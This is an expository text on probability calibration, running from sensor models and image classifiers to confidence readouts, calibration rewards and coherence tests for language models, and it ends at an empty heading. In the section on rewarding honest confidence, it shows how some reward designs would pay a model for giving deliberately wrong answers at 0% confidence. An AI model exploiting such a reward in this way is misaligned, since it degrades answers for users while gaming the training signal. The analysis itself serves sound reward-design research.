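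A sensor model can also include the conditions in which the sensor works. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (Belle and Levesque, 2018) describes a sonar whose variance rises from 1 to 16 when the temperature drops below zero. Bacchus and colleagues imagine a sensor that can detect a book only when the light is on. If the book's presence and the light being on are independent and each has a prior probability of 1/2, detecting the book makes it certain that the light is on. A program that conditioned on the book being in the room, rather than on its detection, would leave the probability that the light is on at 1/2.

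All this is easy to inspect, because someone can test every number against the sensor. But the designer has to think of the temperature and the light in advance.

### What a network's output means

An image classifier ends its calculation with one score for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If class i has score zᵢ, its output is:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

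Softmax converts scores of 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "empty road" into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Softmax outputs add up to 1 even in a network with random weights, so their sum is no evidence that they are accurate.

Training could make the network's outputs good probabilities. It lowers the logarithmic penalty, as in amortised inference, but on labelled images. Take a group of images that the network can't tell apart, and let fᵢ be the share of them with label i. If we raise the score zᵢ slightly, the average penalty on the group changes at the rate pᵢ − fᵢ. Suppose 80% of the group show a pedestrian and the network outputs 0.665 for that label. The rate is then −0.135, so a higher score lowers the penalty. Adjusting the scores can keep lowering the average penalty until every output pᵢ equals the corresponding frequency fᵢ.

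Under ideal conditions, the output is a conditional frequency, the share of each class among inputs that look like this one. The conditions are the same as for a network trained on simulations, and the labelled images must also come from the same source as future inputs. None of them holds exactly in practice.

In a finite training set, nearly every photograph is unique, so its own label has a frequency of 1 and all the others 0. A softmax output never quite reaches 1, so even after a network classifies all its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the penalty by enlarging the scores. Doubling the scores above raises the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.665 to 0.867 without any new information about the image. On new images, some of the network's top answers are wrong, and larger scores make it more confident in those too. This is a form of overfitting, in which a network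 fits its training examples at the expense of new ones.

Distribution shift, a difference between the training cases and the cases in which the system is used, causes a separate error. Suppose half of the blurred upright shapes in a training set of city images are pedestrians. The network learns to output about 0.5 for them. On a country road, where perhaps one such shape in 20 is a pedestrian and the rest are posts, it still outputs about 0.5.

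Some inputs belong to none of the network's classes. Softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, so when a deer steps into the road, our network can't output "none of these" and may assign a very high probability to "cyclist". Developers can add a separate check of whether an input resembles the training data. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) calls such checks prudent but warns that changing a few pixels can often defeat them.

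### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training:

1. Freeze the trained network.
2. Run it on labelled images that it didn't see in training, and store the scores.
3. Divide all the scores by a number T, the temperature, apply softmax and calculate the average logarithmic penalty.
4. Try different values of T and keep the one with the lowest penalty.
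5. Divide the scores by that T for every future image.

A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more so. With T = 2, the 0.665 for "pedestrian" falls to 0.506. The order of the classes doesn't change, so neither does the accuracy. A modest set of images is enough to fit T because it is only one number, but one number can't correct errors that go in different directions. If a network is overconfident at night and underconfident by day, a T that improves one will make the other worse.

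An ensemble takes more computing because developers train several networks on the same task, usually from different random starting weights, then run all of them on each new image and average their outputs. If three networks give "pedestrian" 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the ensemble gives it 0.75, so disagreement lowers the confidence. The logarithmic penalty of the average is never higher than the average of the members' penalties. In this example, if there is a pedestrian, the ensemble's penalty is 0.288 and the average of the members' penalties is 0.358. The best single member may do better than the ensemble, however.

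Networks trained on the same images can make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Jha and colleagues say that ensembles improve performance but don't provide assurance, because there is no reason to think their members fail independently. They find it more plausible that different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a radar, would fail independently.

### What studies of recent vision models find

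In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were systematically overconfident. Later studies confirmed this and found that distribution shift made it worse. The finding is still often repeated as a general fact about neural networks, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, show that it does not hold for some newer designs. They compared ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three designs from the early 2020s, with three older ones, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer networks were underconfident. The calibration error in the table is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

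| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (newer) | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer (older) | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

The more accurate network had the worse probabilities, but temperature scaling corrected most of the error.

Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five of these applied 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and the other two used new photographs. Shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident network but can improve that of an underconfident one. On one of the sets of new photographs, the calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. The improvement seems to come from two errors that partly cancel, so it would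 be unwise to count on it for a shift of a different size.

Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence, and therefore the cancellation. For EVA, scaling worked on ordinary images and mild corruptions. At the two most severe levels of corruption, where a user would most need the correction, it left the calibration error 0.018 and 0.034 higher than without scaling.

The results also depend on the subject of the images. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests large models for satellite and other geographic images. For three of them, Panopticon, DOFA-Base and OLMo-Base, calibration error changed more favourably under the most severe shift with an ensemble than with temperature scaling. In *Seeing is Believing,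 but How Much?* (2025), models that accept images but state their confidence in words remained systematically overconfident. A developer can't tell from a network's age or accuracy which way its probabilities will err, and has to test it on images like those it will be used on.

### From perception errors to a claim about the whole system

We can't judge whether a car is safe from a probability for one image. Jha and colleagues divide the argument for safety into two parts: the system's model of the world must be accurate enough, and its actions must be safe if that model is right. They think conventional software can usually check the actions, so the main difficulty is the model of the world.

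Their example is the Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car's sensors classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, switching back and forth several times. Each time the class changed, the software predicted her path without using her tracking history. It therefore never correctly predicted where she was going, although it had detected her for several seconds. Better calibrated probabilities for each image would not have fixed this, because the software discarded the earlier evidence that the sonar robot's filter carries forward in its weights.

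In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) show how to get from perception errors to a claim about the whole system. They treat the vision network as a noisy sensor and ignore its stated confidence. They divide the system's possible states into small tiles, place the system in each tile, record 100 or 200 estimates from its perception and count how often each error occurs. Because the number of trials is limited, they give each error probability as a range. For example, if an error occurred in 20 of 200 trials, a 95% interval for its probability runs from about 6% to 15%. The method then widens this interval to allow for the number of possible estimates.

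The method assumes that the controller and the physics are known exactly, so a program can work out which tiles each estimate may lead to next. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a map of states in which each transition has a range of probabilities. A model checker, a program that examines every path through the map, uses the least favourable probabilities within those ranges to calculate a lower bound on the chance that the system meets its requirements, such as reaching a goal without a collision.

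The bound holds only where the ranges are right, so Peper and colleagues collect new data from the environment where the system will work. For each tile, they start from a uniform prior over the error probabilities, update it with the new counts and calculate how much of the posterior lies inside the old ranges, which they call the conformance confidence. The final claim has two levels, for example "we are 70% confident that the system succeeds at least 80% of the time". Multiplying the two gives a single guarantee that the probability of success is at least 56%.

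In a simulation, an agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The lower bounds from ten starting points ran from 0.69 to 0.84. The agent always succeeded in new data from the unshifted environment, so the bounds were cautious. The conformance confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unshifted tests and 0 in ten shifted ones, where the agent succeeded between 2.5% and 50.5% of the time. The confidence separated the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, the borderline cases a user is likely to care most about, because they couldn't say whether those environments were really outside the ranges.

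The other test used camera images of a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The bound was 0.9991, but the two starting points reported were close to the goal, with the car at or near top speed and only a few time steps left. Success from there is much easier to establish than success from the bottom of the valley. The method needed about 23,000 transitions even for this toy problem with two state variables, and Peper and colleagues call scale its most obvious limitation.

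The bounds also depend on choices unrelated to the system's safety. Wider ranges make a new environment more likely to conform but lower the bound. In a test of tile sizes for the simulated agent, the bound was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide, 0.695 with 0.75-unit tiles and 0.9998 with 0.5-unit tiles. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the bounds were 0.69 to 0.84 for tiles of the same size.

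The experiments report the median conformance confidence over all the tiles, but the theorem behind the claim applies to the most conservative version of the method. With a median of 0.7, nearly half the tiles could have a confidence close to 0, and those might be the tiles next to the barrier. The model also assumes that disturbances are independent from one time step to the next, as the sonar example did for errors. On a real vehicle, fog or low sun can mislead the camera in the same way for many frames in a row, and the vehicle may not recover even if it could have recovered from a single bad estimate.

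## Reading probabilities out of language models

An image classifier has one output for each class on its list, so a developer can read the probability of "pedestrian" directly. A language model has no such output for the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, only probabilities for the next token given all the text so far. We can put the claim to the model as a true-or-false statement, a multiple-choice question or an open question, but each version leads to a different calculation, and ordinary training doesn't force the results to agree. The model therefore has no single probability for the claim, because the result depends on how the claim is worded and how the probability is calculated.

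### Token probabilities and repeated samples

The cheapest readout uses the probabilities of the answer labels:

1. Write out the question with its options labelled A to D, and run the model once.
2. Look up the probabilities that the next token is "A", "B", "C" or "D".
3. Divide each of them by their sum.

Suppose the options are Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, labelled A to D, and the model gives those labels probabilities of 0.18, 0.42, 0.03 and 0.01. The remaining 0.36 goes to other tokens such as "The", which might begin "The answer is B". The four labels total 0.64, so the readout for Canberra is 0.42/0.64, or about 0.66. This is the probability that the next token is "B", given that it is one of the four labels. It leaves out answers that begin with other tokens, which might have named a different city more often.

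If Canberra is option B in a multiple-choice question and the model tends to write "B" whatever it stands for, Canberra's probability will be too high. We can check for this bias by moving Canberra to each of the four positions, and partly correct it by averaging the results. Open questions have no option labels, but one answer can have several wordings. Suppose we ask which country ruled Suriname until 1975, and the model gives "Netherlands" 0.35, "Holland" 0.25 and "France" 0.40. "France" is the most likely single text, but the two names for the correct country have a combined probability of 0.60.

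Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Once the text contains "so the capital must be Sydney", the label for Sydney will have a probability close to 1, because few texts contradict themselves in the next line. The readout then measures how well the label fits the reasoning, which may be wrong.

In repeated sampling, the experimenter asks a model the same question in, say, 10 separate conversations, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates each group's share. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and seven of the 10 answers are Canberra, the estimated probability that the model would answer Canberra again with the same settings is 0.7. A high share doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it in all 10 conversations.

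The settings include a temperature, which divides the scores before softmax, as in temperature scaling. If the model had to choose among the four labels above, it would pick Canberra 66% of the time at temperature 1, 84% at temperature 0.5 and nearly always at temperatures close to 0, even though it has the same information in each case. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 0.14 if the long-run share is 0.7.

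### Written probabilities, probes and decision heads

A verbalised probability is one that the model writes as text. It refers to whatever event the request defines, usually that the answer just given is correct. The model produces the number as it produces any other text, so "90%" is a sample from a distribution over numerals, and the next attempt might produce "85%". These numbers tend to cluster at high values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled 10 responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at high values.

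Instead of asking the model whether its answer is right, a developer can train a probe to predict this. The model answers a few thousand questions, the developer marks each answer as correct or incorrect, and the probe learns to predict the marks from the model's activations (its internal numbers) at one layer and one token. The probe's output is the probability that an answer to a question like those used in training would be marked correct. It may be misleading for other kinds of question, and it depends on the chosen layer and token.

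A decision head is an extra output layer that turns a model's activations into a probability for each option in a declared list. Developers can train a decision head together with the model, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged. The probability then refers to the labels in the training data. If human annotators decided which messages were refund requests, the output for "refund request" estimates how likely an annotator would be to give the message that label, correctly or by mistake.

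*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several readouts on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, using 1,000 trivia questions. It scored each readout by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative readout would score 0.5.

| Readout | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Percentage written by the model | 0.554 |
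| Spread of the probabilities for the first token | 0.701 |
| Probe at the last layer | 0.805 |
| Number of correct answers among 10 samples | 0.999 |

The model wrote near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of the questions but answered only 57.2% of them correctly. Its activations evidently contained information about its errors that its written confidence didn't reflect. Probes at other layers and tokens scored between 0.619 and 0.837. The AUROC of 0.999 is less useful in practice because counting the correct answers requires the answer key. Without the key, a user could only count how often the samples agreed. AUROC also measures only the ranking of answers, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

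### Jev, a model that returns only decisions

Typed-decision models answer yes/no or multiple-choice questions with probabilities and write no free text. The best-known is Jev, which TypeSafe AI opened to early users in September 2026. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

A program sends Jev a state, which is the text or data to judge, and a list of questions. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) describes three types of question, based on TypeSafe's documentation. A "choice" question asks for one of several named options, a "score" question asks for a position on a scale, and a "noul" question asks for the probability that a statement is true. *Jev-IDS* (2026) adds that Jev evaluates questions about the same state independently, and that the calling program has to combine the answers.

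Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a request about a support ticket from a customer whose payouts kept failing and who had to pay two contractors by Friday.

| Question | Type | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this ticket? | choice | billing | 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | noul | yes | 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | score | frustrated | 0.66 |
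| Is the customer asking for a refund? | noul | no | 0.93 |

For the score question, Jev also returned an expected level of 2.34. If we number the four levels from 0 (calm) to 3 (angry), and assign 0.66 to level 2 and the remaining 0.34 to level 3, the expected level is 2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34, so Jev apparently assigned substantial probability only to the top two levels. The developer decides what to do with the numbers. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* suggests a program that goes ahead with a refund request only if its probability is above, say, 85%.

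In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Almeida (2026) says Jev's training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, optimises for "epistemically honest probabilities". According to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), TypeSafe's documentation describes the probabilities as "optimized against outcomes". A proper scoring rule would fit that description, but other rewards might too. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the public evidence, notes that TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, infers from 10,000 requests that Jev reads its probabilities from the internal representations of a pretrained language model. TypeSafe says Jev is not a language model, and the audit found no evidence that could settle the matter.

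Two of the launch claims are weaker than they sound. Almeida explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". A model that assigned 99% confidence when it was right 80% of the time, and 90% when it was right 60% of the time, would fit that description but be badly overconfident. He also says Jev can't hallucinate. It can't invent a citation, because it can only return the declared options, but it can still return the wrong one. Independent tests are more informative. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev's choice probabilities were well calibrated in an evaluation on 37 datasets.

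According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, TypeSafe says that Jev 1.13 doesn't count reliably, loses accuracy on multi-step questions, and drifts as irrelevant material accumulates in the state. Tom's Hardware adds that the state and questions must fit in 64,000 tokens and that Jev may respond to the literal wording of a question instead of its meaning. Version 1.14.0 added image input, a new question type and longer context as experimental features, but TypeSafe warns in its release post, *Jev*, that these have "way too much jaggedness" for it to vouch for them in production.

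Other limits come from outside measurements. *Typed Decision Models* reports that the probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and that none of 2.4 million answers was 0. The lowest probability Jev has been seen to give, 0.01, is therefore ten times too high for an event that happens once in 1,000 cases. When one group of researchers repeated a run with identical requests, 4 of 510 labels changed. Even a typed-decision model can have more than one readout for the same claim. In one application, asking a separate noul question about each option and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gave much better calibrated probabilities than asking a single choice question.

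### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt, and training makes text like the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the model's stated confidence does not affect its score. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.6 whether it states 60% or 100% confidence, so the scoring does not reward it for reporting doubt.

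Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR) subtracts a Brier penalty from that score. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for the stated confidence, the reward is z − (c − z)². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecaster, so the expected reward is:

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

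Honesty is now the best policy.

| Stated confidence, when p = 0.6 | Expected reward for correctness alone | Expected reward with the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 |

When the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty, an honest model with probability p of being right expects p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would favor deliberate errors, since a wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets a perfect score, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success expects a penalty of 0.24. Subtracting the logarithmic penalty from the correctness reward can also favor deliberate errors, even though it is a proper score too. An honest attempt with p = 0.6 then expects 0.6 − 0.673, which is below the 0 that a deliberate error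 receives.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward written differently. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with the same accuracy that always wrote 35.8% would have a calibration error of 0 but a Brier score of 0.230. The trained model's lower Brier score shows that it distinguished some of its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than only lowering its confidence on every question.

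They also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty while it was still reasoning. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the marker doesn't change the answer, writing it gives a higher expected reward when 3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. This holds when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The designers set this threshold by choosing the four rewards. After training, the model marked 58.7% of its wrong answers across six datasets, up from 38.0%.

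### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before it starts reasoning or after it has answered. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that these numbers refer to different events. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six out of 10 attempts. Before an attempt, the right confidence is 60%. Afterwards, the right confidence depends on the particular solution the model produced, and might be 95% for one attempt and 10% for another.

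CALIBER trains the model to give both numbers. The target for the earlier number is the share of attempts at the problem that succeed, and the target for the later one is whether that particular attempt succeeded. The choice of target matters more for the later number. Training the earlier number on single attempts would make the signal noisier, but the best value would still be 60%, because single results average out to the success rate. If the later number were trained on the success rate, however, training would do little to lower the model's confidence after a bad attempt.

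Finlay and colleagues tested CALIBER on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. On a set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error was 52.5% lower than with the best method that asks for a single confidence, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. On questions unlike those in training, CALIBER had the lowest calibration error and Brier score on two of three test sets. Training had to begin with only the reward for the earlier confidence, because using all the rewards from the start made optimisation difficult.

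### When training stays stuck at high values

Reinforcement learning can fail to produce honest confidence even when the reward favours it, because a model learns only from what it writes. If it almost always states 90% or more, training provides little information about how lower numbers would be rewarded. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of confidences a model states before this training the "confidence prior", although it is not a prior in the Bayesian sense.

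The push towards any confidence value is provably proportional to how often the model already writes it. If πᵢ is the probability of writing value i, uᵢ its expected reward and J the model's average reward, the push is πᵢ(uᵢ − J). Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% in 98 of 100 cases and 30% in the other two. The push towards 30% is about 0.008. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 13 times as large.

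When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the calibration error fell, but the AUROC did not improve. The model mostly used a few confidence values, and training changed how often it gave each one until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. It did not get better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They found the same narrow range of values with other training methods of this kind.

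CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The base model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for a right answer is halfway between the question's success rate and 100%, and for a wrong answer it is halfway between the success rate and 0%. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which averages out at the success rate of 40%. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0% or 100%, the developers then select equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns confidence from all the selected answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

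Starting from this stage improved calibration and discrimination on 16 benchmarks for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. One of the five, Rewarding Doubt, first trains the model to answer correctly, then stops training its reasoning and adjusts only its confidence. This separation keeps the confidence reward from encouraging deliberate errors, but it doesn't widen the range of confidence values the model samples.

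Cacioli shows that a poor choice of examples can easily spoil the training. His registered plan was to train Gemma 3 4B only on questions where its most frequent answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn mistakes. This made nearly all the confidence targets 95%, and the AUROC of the written confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he put the other questions back, which was not part of the plan, the AUROC rose to 0.774. But the model wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and the answers it gave 95% were right only 77.1% of the time. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell by 7.5 points.

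### ConfidenceBench

Most of these experiments used small models. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the written confidence of larger commercial models, using 200 multiple-choice questions written for the test and kept private so that no model could have trained on them. There are 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time giving a probability that the answer was right.

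Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse.

| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Honest guessing | 0.1875 |
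| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a probability of either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly every answer. It did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Larger models generally outscored smaller ones from the same company and generation.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. They conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, although its score and that of Claude Opus 4.6 are the same to three decimal places. The comparison with the human volunteer also looks different once we allow for accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so writing 82.7% every time would have given it a score of 0.143. Its actual confidences improved on that by 0.040. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per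 question, got 70.5% right. Writing 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's confidences improved on that by 0.103. This one person was much better than the model at telling good answers from bad ones, though we can't generalise from a single volunteer.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether a similar request helps language models. One prompt asked for a single probability. The other asked for five, each weighted by how likely the model thought it was, and a program calculated the weighted average. For example, a model read about Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and was asked how likely he was to both drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was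 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

The main study used six configurations of recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It covered five biases known from research on people:

- being drawn towards an irrelevant number
- overestimating in hindsight how predictable an outcome was
- neglecting base rates
- judging two things together to be likelier than one of them alone
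- favouring the status quo or a default

Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed a difference in the predicted direction. Only one difference exceeded the minimum that Jhang had decided beforehand would matter, and it was a change for the worse. When gpt-oss-120b had already learned that an outcome had happened, it gave that outcome a lower probability if it had to give five estimates.

A follow-up tested the request for weights separately from their use in the average. Asking for weights raised the error on problems with an exact Bayesian answer by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights, instead of a plain average of the same five numbers, changed that error by only about 0.05 points. The harm therefore came from the request, which changed the estimates themselves. The model writes all five estimates in one response, where the earlier ones can influence the later ones, so their errors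 are even less likely to be independent than those of the separate answers that Zou and Liu averaged. In Jhang's Bayesian problems, asking the model to write out the calculation step by step worked far better and brought the error close to its minimum.

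## Coherence: whether a system's probabilities agree with each other

A coherence test checks whether a system's probabilities for related claims satisfy a law of probability. It needs no answer key, so it also works on questions nobody can answer yet.

### The checks as formulas

| Check | Formula | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 and 0.6 |
| Exclusive options that cover every case | P(A₁) + … + P(Aₖ) = 1 | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 |
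| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B) | 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.66 for both |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 0.5 for A and for B, 0.9 for A given B, 0.3 for A given not B |
| Two forms of one question | Both probabilities are equal | 0.84 and 0.97 |

The law of total probability holds because whenever A happens, it happens either with B or without it. In the table's example, the right side is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, which conflicts with the 0.5 given to A directly.

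A coherence test is fair only if its questions describe the same event or linked events. TypeSafe warns that Jev's answers to separate questions need not satisfy such formulas, because the probabilities for a choice question are relative to the listed options, unlike those for a yes/no question. If a ticket might belong to none of the listed teams, the yes/no probabilities for the teams can correctly add up to less than 1. The tester therefore has to state that exactly one option applies.

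Answers rarely satisfy a formula exactly, so testers allow some tolerance. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) passes an answer that misses by at most 0.05. Probabilities of 0.80 for a claim and 0.25 for its negation just pass, while the conjunction in the table fails by 0.06. Feng ran 12,000 such tests on each of 21 openly released typed-decision models, and their scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. The models did worst on the negation tests, where none scored above 32.5. When the negated question began "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", an average of 7% of the pairs passed.

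### An early finding and a possible cause

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that should be zero, including these two:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

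Both formulas follow from the axioms, but the models violated them to different degrees, as people did in earlier experiments. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out near zero on average. Sums with one extra plus term came out too high, and those with two extra came out higher still. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that each answer is pulled towards one half. In the account they favour, a system with an underlying probability θ draws N samples from it, adds β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures, and reports on average:

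(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

This is Carnap's formula with two categories. With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.9 is reported as 0.833 and one of 0.1 as 0.167. These still add up to 1, so this systematic bias passes the negation check. But if three exclusive options have underlying probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reported values add up to 13/12, or about 1.08, so the same bias fails a check that adds up all three.

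### Incoherence as a trader's profit

Violations of different probability formulas are hard to compare directly, but each can be measured by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, scores sets of related forecasts about news events this way, with a larger profit meaning a worse score. GPT-4o mini had an average violation of 0.036 on negation pairs, and 43% of the pairs failed. The 0.036 is not a gap between probabilities, so it isn't comparable with the figures from other studies below.

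Paleka and colleagues also adjusted the model's forecasts to remove the profit on negation pairs. After four rounds, the average violation was 0.004 and 9% of the pairs failed. Paraphrases, which the adjustments did not target, improved less, with failures falling from 27% to 17%.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the largest guaranteed profit from betting against a model's probabilities across many linked events. The events come from stock returns. Incoherence was greater when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

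### Ten questions about one text

Three preprints from autumn 2026, none peer-reviewed when it appeared, test current systems in more detail. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, on 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. For example, a hypothesis might follow from a premise, contradict it or do neither. Each text came with ten questions. Three questions for each label asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The tenth asked which label applied.

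They read Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the first token of its answer and from the numbers it wrote.

| 480 pairs of a statement and its negation | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both probabilities above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both probabilities below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

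Qwen's two readouts erred in opposite directions. A program that accepted any statement given a probability above one half would have rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs if it used the first-token probabilities, but would more often have accepted both if it used the probabilities Qwen wrote as numbers. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from the readout method.

Li and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for Jev's advantage. A system that always answers near 0 or 1 can have a low error for that reason alone, so they compared 253 pairs in which both systems gave the statement a similar probability. On these pairs, Jev's average error was 0.028, against 0.257 for Qwen's first tokens. Jev's answers vary slightly between identical requests, but this accounts for an error of only about 0.013.

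Jev did worse when there were more than two possibilities. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Its probabilities for single labels were on average 0.047 too high, and those for "either of the other two" were 0.043 too low. A pull towards one half would produce this pattern, because single labels should average 1/3 and their complements 2/3. But it would also lower the average for statements with "not", and Jev got that average about right.

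The study tested only one language model, one version of Jev and one wording for each kind of question. Jev's probability changed by 0.060 on average when the same complement was described as "Y or Z" instead of "not X". This is almost as large as its negation error, so the wording may affect Jev's probabilities more than the logic does. The error also depends on the task. Li and colleagues cite one audit that found an error of 0.016 on topic classification and another that found 0.045 on 48 judging examples.

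### Reasoning through a hidden cause

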